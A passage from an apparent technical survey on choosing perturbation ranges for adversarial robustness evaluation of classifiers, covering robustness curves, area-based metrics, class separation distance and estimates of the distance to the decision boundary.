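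| Range | Robust error, first classifier | Robust error, second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/7 |
| 2 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| 3 | 2/7 | 3/7 |
| 4 | 4/7 | 3/7 |

The lead changes at every step, and adding more points would extend the pattern to any number of ranges. So testing at three or five ranges instead of one gives no guarantee about the ranges in between. But the theorem doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the proof places the data specifically to produce the reversals.

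### A bend at the training range

A curve can also show that a network has adapted to a particular range. Risse and colleagues plotted curves on four data sets for networks trained with the margin penalty and with adversarial training. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, the slope changes at roughly ε = 0.1, the range for which both networks were optimised. They interpret this as a possible sign of overfitting. If training moves the boundary to just over 0.1 from the inputs, robust error at 0.1 will be low, even though slightly larger perturbations still fool the network.

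The bend is weak evidence on its own, because a method that works as intended could produce one too. Training for a range of 0.1 doesn't require the network to keep its boundary any farther away than that. Whether this is a problem depends on whether 0.1 means anything outside the experiment. If it is the measured limit of some sensor's error, the network has learned exactly what it should. If it is a convention, the low error at 0.1 makes the network look more robust than it is, and an evaluator who tests only at 0.1 can't detect this. As Risse et al. point out, plotting the curve can expose the effect but doesn't prevent it.

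### One curve for each norm

A curve covers every perturbation size in one norm, but the norm must still be chosen. For a linear classifier, switching from one ℓp norm to another only stretches the curve horizontally, because only the length of the weight vector w changes in the formula for the distance to the boundary. The stretching factor depends on the classifier's weights, so two curves that cross in ℓ2 may not cross in ℓ∞. Risse and colleagues give an example with two linear classifiers.

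They found the same problem in their CIFAR-10 networks. A network with a margin penalty for ℓ2 was more robust than the one with the two-norm penalty at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 2/255, but less robust at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.1. Both sizes are in the typical range for their norms.

The differences between norms can be much larger. In the comparison by Scionis and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 network that ranked first in ℓ∞ over the whole curve was in the bottom half in ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 (the number of pixels changed). A network trained for ℓ1 ranked in the top three in those other norms but 16th of 20 in ℓ∞.

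### The area under the curve

A whole curve is awkward to put in a table, and when two curves cross, neither network is more robust at every ε. Several researchers therefore summarise the curve by an area. The easiest way is to integrate robust accuracy, A(ε) = 1 − R(ε), from 0 to some maximum E.

A single input contributes a strip of height 1 that ends at d(x), or at E if the boundary is farther away than that. The length of the strip is min(d(x), E), the smaller of the two. Averaging over n inputs gives

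∫₀ᴱ A(ε) dε = (1/n) · Σ min(d(xᵢ), E).

The area is therefore the mean boundary distance, with every distance above E counted as E.

With E = 8/255, network A's area is the average of 1/255 and 8/255, which is 4.5/255, and network B's is 6/255. With E = 12/255, A's area rises to 6.5/255 and B's stays at 6/255. The order reverses at E = 11/255. The evaluator must now choose E instead of ε, and that choice still decides which network ranks higher. The area does change more gradually than the score at a single ε. Moving ε from just below 6/255 to just above it takes B's score from 100% to zero, while a small change in E has only a small effect on either area.

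### Areas without an explicit limit

Two measures don't require the user to choose E. The first is the accuracy-robustness area (ARA), which Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) introduced in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*. It is the area between a network's accuracy under attack and the accuracy of a naive classifier, such as one that always guesses the same class. The area ends where the network does no better than the naive classifier, so the limit depends on the network. The paper presents ARA as an improvement on metrics that stop at an arbitrary ε.

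Woods and colleagues measure perturbations by their root-mean-square size, which is the ℓ2 length divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. If the accuracy falls in a roughly straight line, the ARA is about

½ · S · (A₀ − N),

where S is the perturbation size at which the network becomes useless, A₀ is its ordinary accuracy and N is the naive accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they compared their own network with an adversarially trained one from Madry's group.

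| | Madry's group | Woods and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 90.9% | 68.4% |
| Size at which the network becomes useless | about 0.03 | about 0.07 |
| ARA | 0.0124 | 0.0197 |

The second network has a much larger ARA even though it makes more than three times as many mistakes on ordinary images. Its curve is better only for perturbations above about 0.013, an ℓ2 length of 0.72, so the first network would score better in a test at the customary ℓ2 range of 0.5. Much of the second network's larger area comes from big perturbations. Its limit of 0.07 is an ℓ2 length of about 3.9, roughly the smallest distance Risse and colleagues found between two CIFAR-10 images of different classes.

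The baseline matters as well. On a problem with ten equally common classes, the naive accuracy is 10%, and applying the ARA formula to networks A and B gives

- A: 1/255 × 0.9 + 11/255 × 0.4 = 5.3/255
- B: 6/255 × 0.9 = 5.4/255

so B is slightly ahead, whereas A had the larger area when we measured down to zero.

Scionis and colleagues propose a second measure, the Defense Optimality Index, which they recommend for ranking networks without a reference ε. For each test image, they find the largest boundary distance that any network in a pool achieves. These distances define the curve of a hypothetical best network. A network's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the best curve, with both areas measured up to the perturbation size at which the best curve reaches zero.

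The upper limit is the largest boundary distance of any image for any network in the pool, so no distance is cut off and, by the area identity, the area equals the mean boundary distance. The denominator is the same for every network in the pool, so the index ranks networks by mean boundary distance. An evaluator who uses the index has in effect made E as large as possible.

That choice changes how networks rank. On ImageNet, the network with the highest robust accuracy at the customary ℓ∞ range of 4/255 (54.1%) ranks only fourth by the index. One of the networks ranked above it has a robust accuracy of 51.3% at 4/255. Their curves must therefore cross, so crossings must be more common in ℓ∞ than the single reversal beyond the customary range suggests.

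### What an uncapped average rewards

A single input can contribute an arbitrarily large distance to a mean, so a network can score well while failing on many inputs. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, studied this problem for randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. If the right label has probability p under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the method guarantees that label for all perturbations with an ℓ2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function used in the linear example. The average certified radius is the mean of these guaranteed lengths, counting inputs that the method gets wrong as zero.

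An input's radius grows very fast as p approaches 1. With σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.7 to the radius, about as much as raising p from 0 to 0.76.

Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a data set with two equally common classes. One gives every input the same class. The other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input. Since nobody knows p exactly, the evaluator estimates it from noisy copies, and more copies allow a larger guarantee.

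| Noisy copies per input | Always the same answer | Right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The useless constant classifier scores higher at both 50 and 200 copies, and its lead grows without limit as the number of copies increases. Capping each radius at 1 would prevent this, because the classifier could then average at most 0.5. An upper limit E is therefore worth having, even though it's hard to choose.

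The average also influenced which training methods researchers developed. Sun et al. looked at ten papers that claimed the best results for randomised smoothing with their own networks. Seven based the claim on the average certified radius alone, without an improvement at every radius. The training methods Sun et al. tested all raised the average but did worse on the inputs that were hardest to classify. They then got the best average on CIFAR-10 up to that point by discarding hard inputs during training, giving more weight to easy ones and making one further change. They recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test inputs instead of the average, which amounts to going back to a curve.

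### Ending the area at a minimum accuracy

McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, cut the curve off by accuracy instead of perturbation size. Their argument is practical. If a machine that reads addresses in a post office costs more than it saves once its error rate exceeds 5%, nobody will run it at 10% or 40%, so the difference between those two rates is irrelevant. The user sets a minimum accuracy τ, and the expected viable performance is

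EVP(τ) = ∫₀ᴰ A(ε) dε,

where D is the range at which accuracy first drops below τ.

The name comes from reading the area as an expected value. If every perturbation size up to some large maximum is equally likely, and accuracy below τ counts as zero, the expected accuracy is proportional to this area. Equal likelihood is an odd assumption for attacks, since an attacker usually chooses the largest size that serves the purpose rather than a random one. It makes more sense for noise whose strength varies from day to day. For such noise, the user can put the real distribution of strengths into the general formula that McCoppin et al. start from.

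ROBY, an earlier tool, also uses a minimum accuracy. As McCoppin and colleagues describe it, ROBY measures how large the perturbations can get before accuracy falls below that minimum, then divides this size by the largest plausible perturbation. The user therefore has to choose both the minimum accuracy and the largest plausible perturbation, while EVP requires only τ.

But the choice of τ can affect the ranking of networks as much as the choice of ε did. One comparison on CIFAR used four ResNet-50 networks, one trained ordinarily and three trained adversarially at different ℓ2 ranges. The ordinary network had the highest EVP when τ was above about 95%, and the network trained at a range of 0.25 had the highest when τ was between 85% and 95%. As τ fell further, the best network was one trained at successively larger ranges. In another comparison, with τ = 70%, a network trained at 0.5 scored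 higher than networks trained at larger ranges, because their gains came at accuracies below 70%, which EVP does not count.

Raising τ from 50% to 51% reverses the ranking of networks A and B. If τ is 50% or less, A's area is measured up to 12/255 and comes to 6.5/255, so A beats B. If τ is 51%, A's area is measured only up to 1/255, and B's area is six times as large. McCoppin et al. plan to look at softer thresholds, which would smooth out the jump.

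I think most users will find τ easier to justify than ε, since it depends on what errors cost, and a business or hospital can often estimate that. Where nobody can, McCoppin et al. suggest a default that lies a fixed statistical distance above guessing:

τ = 1/C + 0.5 · √( (1/C)(1 − 1/C) ),

where C is the number of classes. This gives 75% for two classes, 25% for ten and 1.7% for a thousand. A classifier for ImageNet that is right 1.7% of the time is clearly better than guessing, but it's hard to think of a use for it.

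### Curves for random noise

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use the name "robustness curve" for something different. They add Gaussian noise to the inputs and measure how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, by the mean squared error for numerical predictions and by a similar score for predicted class probabilities. The error varies from one draw of noise to the next, so they take its upper limit with 95% confidence,

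θ(σ) = the smallest θ such that P(error ≤ θ) ≥ 0.95,

and estimate it by repeated sampling. The curve plots θ(σ), divided by the error without noise, against σ. A height of 2 means that the error has doubled. The error can grow without any label changing, so this curve isn't a distribution of boundary distances.

They tested one network on each of five data sets, varying σ from 0 to 1 standard deviation of each feature in steps of 0.01. They then fitted a Gompertz function, an S-shaped function common in studies of growth, to each curve. Every fit had an R² above 0.99.

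There are two ways to choose a range from the fitted curve. One is to use the "knee", the point of sharpest curvature before the steep part. The other is to use the σ at which the error has doubled. The table gives both values for noise on all numerical features.

| Data set | σ at the knee | σ at which the error doubles |
|---|---|---|
| US cancer deaths by year | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Flu vaccination by country | 0.26 | 0.07 |
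| Heart disease | 0.16 | above 1 |
| Breast cancer | 0 | 0.30 |
| MNIST | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Levene and Harris recommend the doubling rule for the first two data sets, where the network predicts a number, and the knee for the other three. The doubling rule makes sense for cancer deaths, because at the knee the error is already almost 18 times the original. But a smooth curve doesn't always have a natural cutoff. For breast cancer, the knee lies at zero, so the recommended rule would allow no noise.

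They also rank the data sets by a robustness index. For each pair of data sets, they rescale both fitted curves to run from 0 to 1 and calculate the fraction of the interval from σ = 0 to σ = 1 where one curve lies below the other. A data set's index is the average of its fractions. Cancer deaths come first with 0.99, followed by flu vaccination (0.66), breast cancer (0.40), heart disease (0.28) and MNIST (0.17).

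The rescaling removes the most important information, which is how much the error grows. At σ = 1, the fitted error for cancer deaths is more than 90 times the original error, while for heart disease it is less than double. Yet the index ranks cancer deaths as far more robust, because its curve rises later relative to its own final height. The networks for the first two data sets also had only 31 data points each, and Levene and Harris tested them on their training data. I wouldn't rely much on the ranking, but the curves are easy to produce for any model, since they require only its inputs and outputs.

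### What a curve costs

Computing a robustness curve requires finding a minimal perturbation for every test input, which Risse and colleagues say takes a lot of computation for state-of-the-art networks and large data sets. That was probably a good reason to report one range in 2020, but it's a weaker reason now.

Scionis and colleagues built combinations of attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation within a fixed number of queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. Their largest combination uses 12,000 queries per image and gives the whole curve for one norm. AutoAttack, which gives a single point, needed up to about 6,700 in ℓ∞ on the networks they set aside for testing. A 4,000-query version of their combination came within 1.5 percentage points of AutoAttack's robust accuracy at the customary ℓ∞ range on all 30 networks. These query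 counts exclude the computation needed to design the combinations, which required first running every attack on 17 other networks.

A 4,000-query evaluation is often enough to reject a new network. More queries can only lower the network's measured robust accuracy, so if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established network's curve after 12,000 at every perturbation size, running another 8,000 won't change the ranking. A better attack might still lower the established network's curve, so the rejection holds only for the attacks in the pool.

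Using a weaker attack to save computation is riskier. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained image networks at a fixed ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.25, using projected gradient descent with 10 steps and then with 200. Of the images it classified correctly without an attack, one vision transformer still got 60.1% right under the short attack but only 8.4% under the long one. Another lost just 2 percentage points. Across all the networks, the long attack took 41 GPU-hours and the short one about 2. An evaluator who spreads a fixed amount of computation over twenty perturbation sizes may have enough only for the short attack at each, and two networks' curves could then cross merely because the attack failed more often on one of them.

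### The scale that is still missing

If one network's curve lies below another's at every range, the first network ranks as more robust at any ε, and it also has the larger area for any E and the larger EVP for any τ. An evaluator can then rank the two without choosing a range. This is the best case for publishing curves, since a test at a single ε could not have shown that the choice didn't matter.

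When two networks' robustness curves cross, someone has to decide which perturbation sizes matter. Scionis et al. advise choosing between the networks by the sizes that matter most for the application, because the area doesn't show whether a network is strong against small perturbations or large ones. Risse et al. also concede that "some concept of scale" remains necessary, especially when curves cross. They looked for that scale in the data by measuring how far an input lies from the nearest one with a different label.

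## Setting the range from the distance between classes

A range set from the data is the same for every network, so nobody can adjust it to suit one. The usual starting point is the class separation distance, the smallest distance between two data points with different labels. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call this distance 2r and argue that a classifier can in principle withstand perturbations up to r without losing any accuracy.

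### Why half the distance

The argument runs as follows:

1. If the closest points of different classes are 2r apart, balls with a radius below r around points of different classes never overlap.
2. A classifier can therefore give each ball the label of the point at its centre, which makes it accurate and robust on all of these points.
3. So any accuracy that a network loses to perturbations smaller than r is avoidable in principle.

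Yang and colleagues construct such a classifier, which measures the distance from an input to the nearest point of each class and picks the closest class. If a perturbation moves a picture of a cat by less than r, the result is, by the triangle inequality, more than 2r − r = r from every dog. It is therefore closer to the original cat than to any dog, so the label is still "cat". Robust networks usually lose some accuracy on ordinary images, and Yang and colleagues use this construction to argue that the loss isn't inevitable.

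The guarantee does not cover perturbations larger than r. For example, if two points with different labels lie at 0 and 1 on a line, r is 0.5. If perturbations of up to 0.6 are allowed, an attacker can move either point to 0.5, and whatever label the classifier gives to 0.5 is wrong for one of them. The same happens in any norm, because the midpoint between the two closest points with different labels is exactly r from both.

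The conflict between accuracy and robustness starts at half the smallest distance between images from different classes, because the classifier has to be right on the perturbed versions of both images. The smallest distance Risse and colleagues measured was 0.27, so the conflict in their data starts at about 0.135. They put the start later. They write that on CIFAR-10 any classifier must trade accuracy against robustness from an ℓ∞ range of about 0.25, where it becomes possible to turn an image into one from another class.

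### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. Their datasets included SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains small versions of ImageNet pictures from nine broad classes.

| Data set | Smallest distance (2r) | r | Attack range they used | r divided by the range |
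|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 18 |

"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" summarises the distance between classes as 3 to 7 times the typical attack range. That distance is 2r, but the paper's argument is about r, which is only 1.5 to 3.7 times the range on three of the four data sets. The summary leaves out the fourth, Restricted ImageNet, where the distance is 36 times the range. The MNIST figure also depends on the paper's choice of 0.1 as the range. At the customary 0.3, r is only 1.2 times the range.

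Risse and colleagues measured six data sets in several norms, using subsets of up to 10,000 points for most of them. One data set contains smartphone sensor readings of people doing activities such as walking and sitting.

| Data set | Smallest ℓ∞ distance | Half of it | Smallest ℓ2 distance | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 3.03 | 1.52 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
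| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 3.61 | 1.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.135 | 5.24 | 2.62 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Smartphone activity | 0.26 | 0.13 | 1.26 | 0.63 |

A range that is usual for one dataset can suit another badly, as the traffic signs show. They have the same format as CIFAR-10 images, but CIFAR-10's usual ℓ2 range of 0.5 is more than half the smallest ℓ2 distance between classes of signs, and its ℓ∞ range of 8/255 is only just under half the smallest ℓ∞ distance. Risse and colleagues point out that the MNIST range of 0.3 is unusable for the signs.

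MNIST has such a large ℓ∞ distance because two different digits almost always differ completely, black against white, in at least one pixel.

### Possible is not the same as learnable

To check that real networks can reach the predicted robustness, Yang and colleagues trained some with access to the test images. At the ranges in their table, these networks kept at least 99.9% accuracy under attack on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Their best CIFAR-10 network trained without the test images reached 52%. They attribute the gap to training methods that generalise poorly, and they narrowed it somewhat with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

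Another of their experiments suggests that separation alone doesn't show what a network could have learned. They gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between training images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125. Half of 0.125 is still about 16/255, twice the usual range of 8/255. By the same argument, a classifier exists that is accurate and robust at 8/255 on the randomly labelled images, but it would be useless on new images because random labels contain no pattern to learn.

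On CIFAR-10, the average distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label is 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones. So most of the separation arises because any two photographs differ a lot in at least one pixel, whatever they show. Yang and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion because the smallest distance is larger with the real labels than with random ones.

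### Counting the unavoidable errors

At a range just above r, the conflict may involve only two images out of 50,000. Vos and Verwer (2022), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, calculate how much accuracy a classifier must lose at any given range. For a problem with two classes, they link every pair of points that have different labels and overlapping balls. No classifier can be robust at both linked points. They then find the largest possible set of links that share no points, called a maximum matching. The number of links in this set is the smallest number of errors a classifier can make.

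For example, suppose two points with label A lie at 0 and 3 on a line, and two with label B lie at 1 and 6.

| Range | Overlapping pairs | Unavoidable errors | Best possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | 0 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 1.2 | 0 and 1, 3 and 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 1.6 | 0 and 1, 3 and 1, 3 and 6 | 2 | 50% |

At a perturbation size of 1.2 there are two overlaps, but both involve the point at 1, so a classifier needs to fail only on that point. At 1.6 the best classifier does no better than one that always gives the same answer.

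Vos and Verwer recommend choosing ranges that bring the best possible accuracy under attack below 100% but keep it above the share of the larger class. If it stays at 100%, the attacker may be too weak to matter, and if it falls to the share of the larger class, no model can do better than always predicting that class. They tested decision trees on eight data sets, using three ranges for each, which put the best possible accuracy 25%, 50% and 75% of the way between those two limits. With features scaled to run from 0 to 1, a range of 0.1 had no effect on the best possible accuracy for one data set, but on another it left no model able to beat a constant answer.

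Mistakes in the data affect this rule less than they affect r. Two identical inputs with different labels reduce r to zero, but they add at most one unavoidable error to the matching.

The rule probably wouldn't work for photographs. The average CIFAR-10 image is 0.479 from its nearest differently labelled neighbour, so the bound is unlikely to fall far until the range approaches half of that, about 61/255. But perturbations of 32/255 already change the true class of many CIFAR-10 images (see the earlier section), so the rule would give a range at which many of the labels are wrong.

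### Noise up to r

Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, use r as the range for a test with random noise. They call their metric minimal separation corruption robustness, or MSCR. To compute it, an evaluator

1. finds the smallest distance between two data points with different labels and halves it to get r,
2. measures the network's accuracy A₀ on the original test inputs,
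3. adds uniform random noise of at most r to each test input and measures the accuracy Aᵣ on the results,
4. calculates the relative change, MSCR = (Aᵣ − A₀) / A₀.

The evaluator repeats the training and testing several times and averages the results. Siedel and colleagues compared networks trained with different amounts of noise, using 20 runs for CIFAR-10, where r in ℓ∞ is 0.106, or 27/255.

| Largest noise in training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise up to r | MSCR |
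|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 59.3% | −35.4% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% | 88.3% | −0.4% |
| 0.106 (r) | 86.1% | 88.2% | +2.5% |
| 0.15 | 82.0% | 84.2% | +2.7% |

The network trained without noise loses about a third of its accuracy, which Siedel and colleagues interpret as a loss that a better classifier could have avoided. The positive values mean that noise made the network more accurate. Their explanation is that misclassified images tend to lie close to the decision boundary, so noise often pushes them to the correct side.

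Dividing by the original accuracy makes the metric easy to misread. The last network has the best MSCR, but it is the least accurate of the three noise-trained networks on both clean and noisy images. On noisy images, its accuracy is about four points lower than that of the network trained at 0.07. Its MSCR is high partly because its accuracy on clean images is low. An evaluator who uses MSCR should also report both accuracies.

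Siedel and colleagues looked for signs that r is a natural threshold and found none. The accuracy of the network trained without noise falls from 84.1% at a noise level of 0.05 to 76.7% at 0.07, 59.3% at r and 37.5% at 0.15, with no sudden drop after r. They conclude that other noise levels would also work, and that an evaluator who knows which corruptions an application will face should test with those.

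The distance r also did not predict the best noise level for training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images was highest with training noise of 0.01, about a tenth of r, although the improvement over no noise was too small to be statistically significant. On an artificial data set with two features, accuracy was highest with noise of 0.007, nearly twice r.

A short calculation shows why r has no special role for noise in high dimensions. Suppose two images differ by aᵢ in the i-th pixel value, and uniform noise of at most ε moves each value independently. If no difference exceeds 2ε, the share of the first image's noisy copies that also lie within ε of the second image is

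∏ (1 − |aᵢ| / 2ε) ≤ exp(−‖a‖₁ / 2ε),

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. The smallest such sum that Risse and colleagues found between CIFAR-10 images of different classes is about 131. At ε = 0.15, well above r, the share is therefore less than one in 10¹⁸⁰, ignoring the clipping of pixel values at 0 and 1. The two cubes overlap, but random noise practically never reaches the overlap, while an attack can go straight to it. So a loss of accuracy to noise is still avoidable in principle far above r, and the "avoidable loss" that MSCR measures doesn't stop where the metric stops. With only two features, overlaps of this kind matter much sooner.

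### One bad pair and many missing ones

The smallest distance between classes in a data set depends on a single pair of points, and often one of that pair is mislabelled. In SVHN, one training image appears twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five, which makes the distance zero. The next closest pair includes an image with an obviously wrong label. Yang and colleagues had to ignore three of the 73,257 images to get a distance of 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, they found three pictures that each appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog.

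Removing such errors is sensible, but someone has to decide which close pairs are errors and which are difficult cases, and people who decide differently can get different ranges from the same data.

Missing data causes an error in the other direction. Adding points to a data set can only reduce the smallest distance between classes, so a sample makes the classes look further apart than they are. Comparing the subsets that Risse and colleagues used with full training sets gives an idea of the size of this error. The ℓ∞ figures for the full sets come from Yang and colleagues, and the ℓ2 figures come from *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, 2022).

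| Data set and norm | 10,000 images | Full training set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.88 | 0.74 | −16% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.27 | 0.21 | −21% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 3.03 | 2.40 | −21% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ℓ2 | 2.00 | 1.60 | −20% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 3.61 | 2.75 | −24% |

The full sets have 50,000 or 60,000 images. Risse and colleagues also removed duplicates and corrupted images, which may explain part of the difference. Still, there is no reason to think the distance stops shrinking at 60,000 images, and a deployed system may process millions of new ones.

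Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution, but argue that very close pairs must at least be rare, because none appear between the test and training images. This is a fair defence of r as a description of a benchmark, but a weaker reason to rely on r for a system in use, especially one where rare failures have serious consequences.

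### Changes of meaning within r

Even with perfect labels and unlimited data, the argument holds only if every input in a ball has the same correct label as the point at the centre. Non-overlapping balls don't guarantee this, because nobody collected or labelled the images between the data points.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST by trying to alter images so that people would see a different digit. For each of 100 test digits, their algorithm slightly shifted and rotated images of other digits, picked the one closest to the original, and used it to alter the original within a fixed ℓ∞ range. They also made some of the changes by hand. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit.

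| Range | Success, automated | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The customary range for MNIST, 0.3, is below r, which is 0.37 on the full training set. Yet a perturbation within that range can turn about a quarter of the digits into a different digit. A network that keeps its original answer on those changed images is wrong, but its answer counts as correct when robust accuracy is computed.

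Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that had been proven to give 87% of the MNIST test images their original label under every perturbation up to 0.4. The network agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by the algorithm and 12% of those altered by people. The proof was correct, but perturbations of up to 0.4 can change which digit people see, so it also showed that the network ignores some of these changes. The smallest distance between classes in the 10,000-image subset, 0.88, would have allowed this range, since half of it is 0.44.

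CIFAR-10 has the same problem at a much smaller fraction of r. The usual range of 8/255 is less than a third of 27/255, but it was large enough to make some labels wrong in a human study by Bartoldson and colleagues. For example, people no longer called one picture of a horse a horse after the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that attacks should be limited to images that still match their label, which a limit on pixel changes alone can't ensure.

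The suitable range also seems to depend on the network being attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to fool robust networks also fooled people more easily. A range that preserves the meaning of images in attacks on an ordinary network may therefore be too large for a robust one, even though r is the same for both. An earlier paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), advised researchers to set radii carefully and to use human studies when the true label becomes ambiguous.

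For attacks, r is therefore best treated as an upper limit, because some errors on the measured data are unavoidable above it. An evaluator still has to check that the labels are correct for perturbations smaller than r.

A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original classification task. A perfect distance would always place two inputs of the same class closer together than two inputs of different classes. With such a distance, one could classify a new input perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour, without the network. The ℓ2 norm is far from this ideal. In one of their ImageNet examples, a change of ℓ2 length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is spread so thinly that the goldfinch is still recognizable.

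### Distance to a blend of images

Kienitz and colleagues try to find a safer limit by looking at the space between data points. For each image, they take the nearest images of another class, as many as an image has pixel values, and find the weighted average of them that is closest to the original image. Their limit, R*, is the smallest distance between an image and its closest average in the whole data set. The table compares R* with r in ℓ2.

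| Data set | r | R* |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.20 | 1.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.38 | 0.58 |
| SVHN | 0.79 | 0.26 |

On CIFAR-10, most of the blends within r of an image are blurs with no recognisable object. A network trained to be robust up to r would have to classify such a blur as a ship or a frog, which is equivalent to learning from wrong labels. R* is less than half of r on this dataset, and only slightly above the customary ℓ2 range of 0.5. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, R* is larger than r, so it does not narrow the range, although the paper's abstract states that R* is smaller without noting any exceptions. The paper also gives a second set of values for SVHN, 1.00 and 0.53.

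The evidence that training suffers beyond R* is indirect. Out of 450,000 combinations of a CIFAR-10 image and another class, only 132 have a blend within r, and adding those blends to the training data had no measurable effect. Kienitz and colleagues therefore used a looser criterion, comparing each blend with half the distance from its original image to the nearest image of another class, which gave 26,608 blends. When they added these with the original image's label, accuracy on ordinary test images fell. Accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 52% to 60%, but accuracy on images blurred by poor focus fell from 69% to 65%.

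So blends with the wrong label can do harm, but the experiment doesn't show that the harm starts at 0.58. Like r, R* depends on a single image, so one unusually smooth image could set it for the whole data set.

### Text

Language models turn text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an evaluator can perturb in the same way as pixel values. But most lists of numbers near a sentence's embedding don't correspond to any sentence. A ball around the embedding can be free of sentences from other classes because it contains no other sentences at all, and its size is then no evidence of how the network handles real changes in wording. A slightly larger ball around "the film was good" might include "the film was not good" before it includes a harmless rewording.

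Distances between embeddings also depend on the model that produces them. If that model is part of the network under test, the class separation distance depends on both the network and the data, so two networks can get different ranges for the same sentences.

One alternative is to collect paraphrases that people accept as having the same meaning and draw the region around their embeddings. Unlike a ball, this region can extend far in directions that correspond to rewording and stay narrow in directions that change the meaning. It would still contain points that match no sentence, and it would cover only the kinds of rewording in the collection.

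## Estimating the distance to the decision boundary

The boundary distance d(x) depends on the network under test, unlike the distance between classes. An evaluator can report d(x) for each test input instead of recording whether the network passes or fails at a chosen ε. In principle, this removes the need for a perturbation range.

*A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) compares two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. One had ordinary training, and the other had also trained on randomly altered images, some of them noisy. At the customary ℓ∞ range of 8/255, their robust accuracies were 0% and 1.4%, so they looked about equally bad. But the second network's average boundary distance, estimated with attacks, was twice the first's (2.6/255 compared with 1.3/255). A test at 2/255 would probably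 have separated them too, but the evaluator would have had to know in advance to use that range.

Calculating d(x) exactly is feasible only for small networks, so evaluators estimate it for most networks. Successful attacks give upper bounds on d(x), and limits on how steeply the network's scores can change give lower bounds.

### Estimates from above

Suppose a network gives input x the label c. For any other label j, the score gap gⱼ(x) is the score for c minus the score for j, and the label changes when one of these gaps falls below zero. For a neural network, the gradient of the gap takes the place of the weights in the linear distance formula:

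d(x) ≈ minⱼ gⱼ(x) / ‖∇gⱼ(x)‖.

The gradient's length is its ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 perturbations and its ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ perturbations, as in the linear case. This first-order estimate treats the network as linear all the way to the boundary.

A network with a single input number shows how far off that can be. Let t be the distance moved from the input, and let the score gap be

g(t) = 2 − 4t − 4t².

At the input, the gap is 2 and the gradient has size 4, so the first-order estimate is 2/4 = 0.5. The gap reaches zero sooner, at t = 0.366, because it falls faster as t increases. If instead g(t) = 2 − 4t + t², the estimate is still 0.5, but the boundary is at t = 0.586. The first-order estimate can therefore be too large or too small, and the gradient at x isn't enough to tell which.

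DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, repeats the calculation. It moves the input to where the boundary would be if the network were linear, recalculates the gradients there, and continues until the label changes. In the second example, the first step reaches 0.5 and the next reaches 0.583, and a slight overshoot then takes the input across the boundary. In the first example, the label has already changed at 0.5, so DeepFool stops there and returns a distance that is too large.

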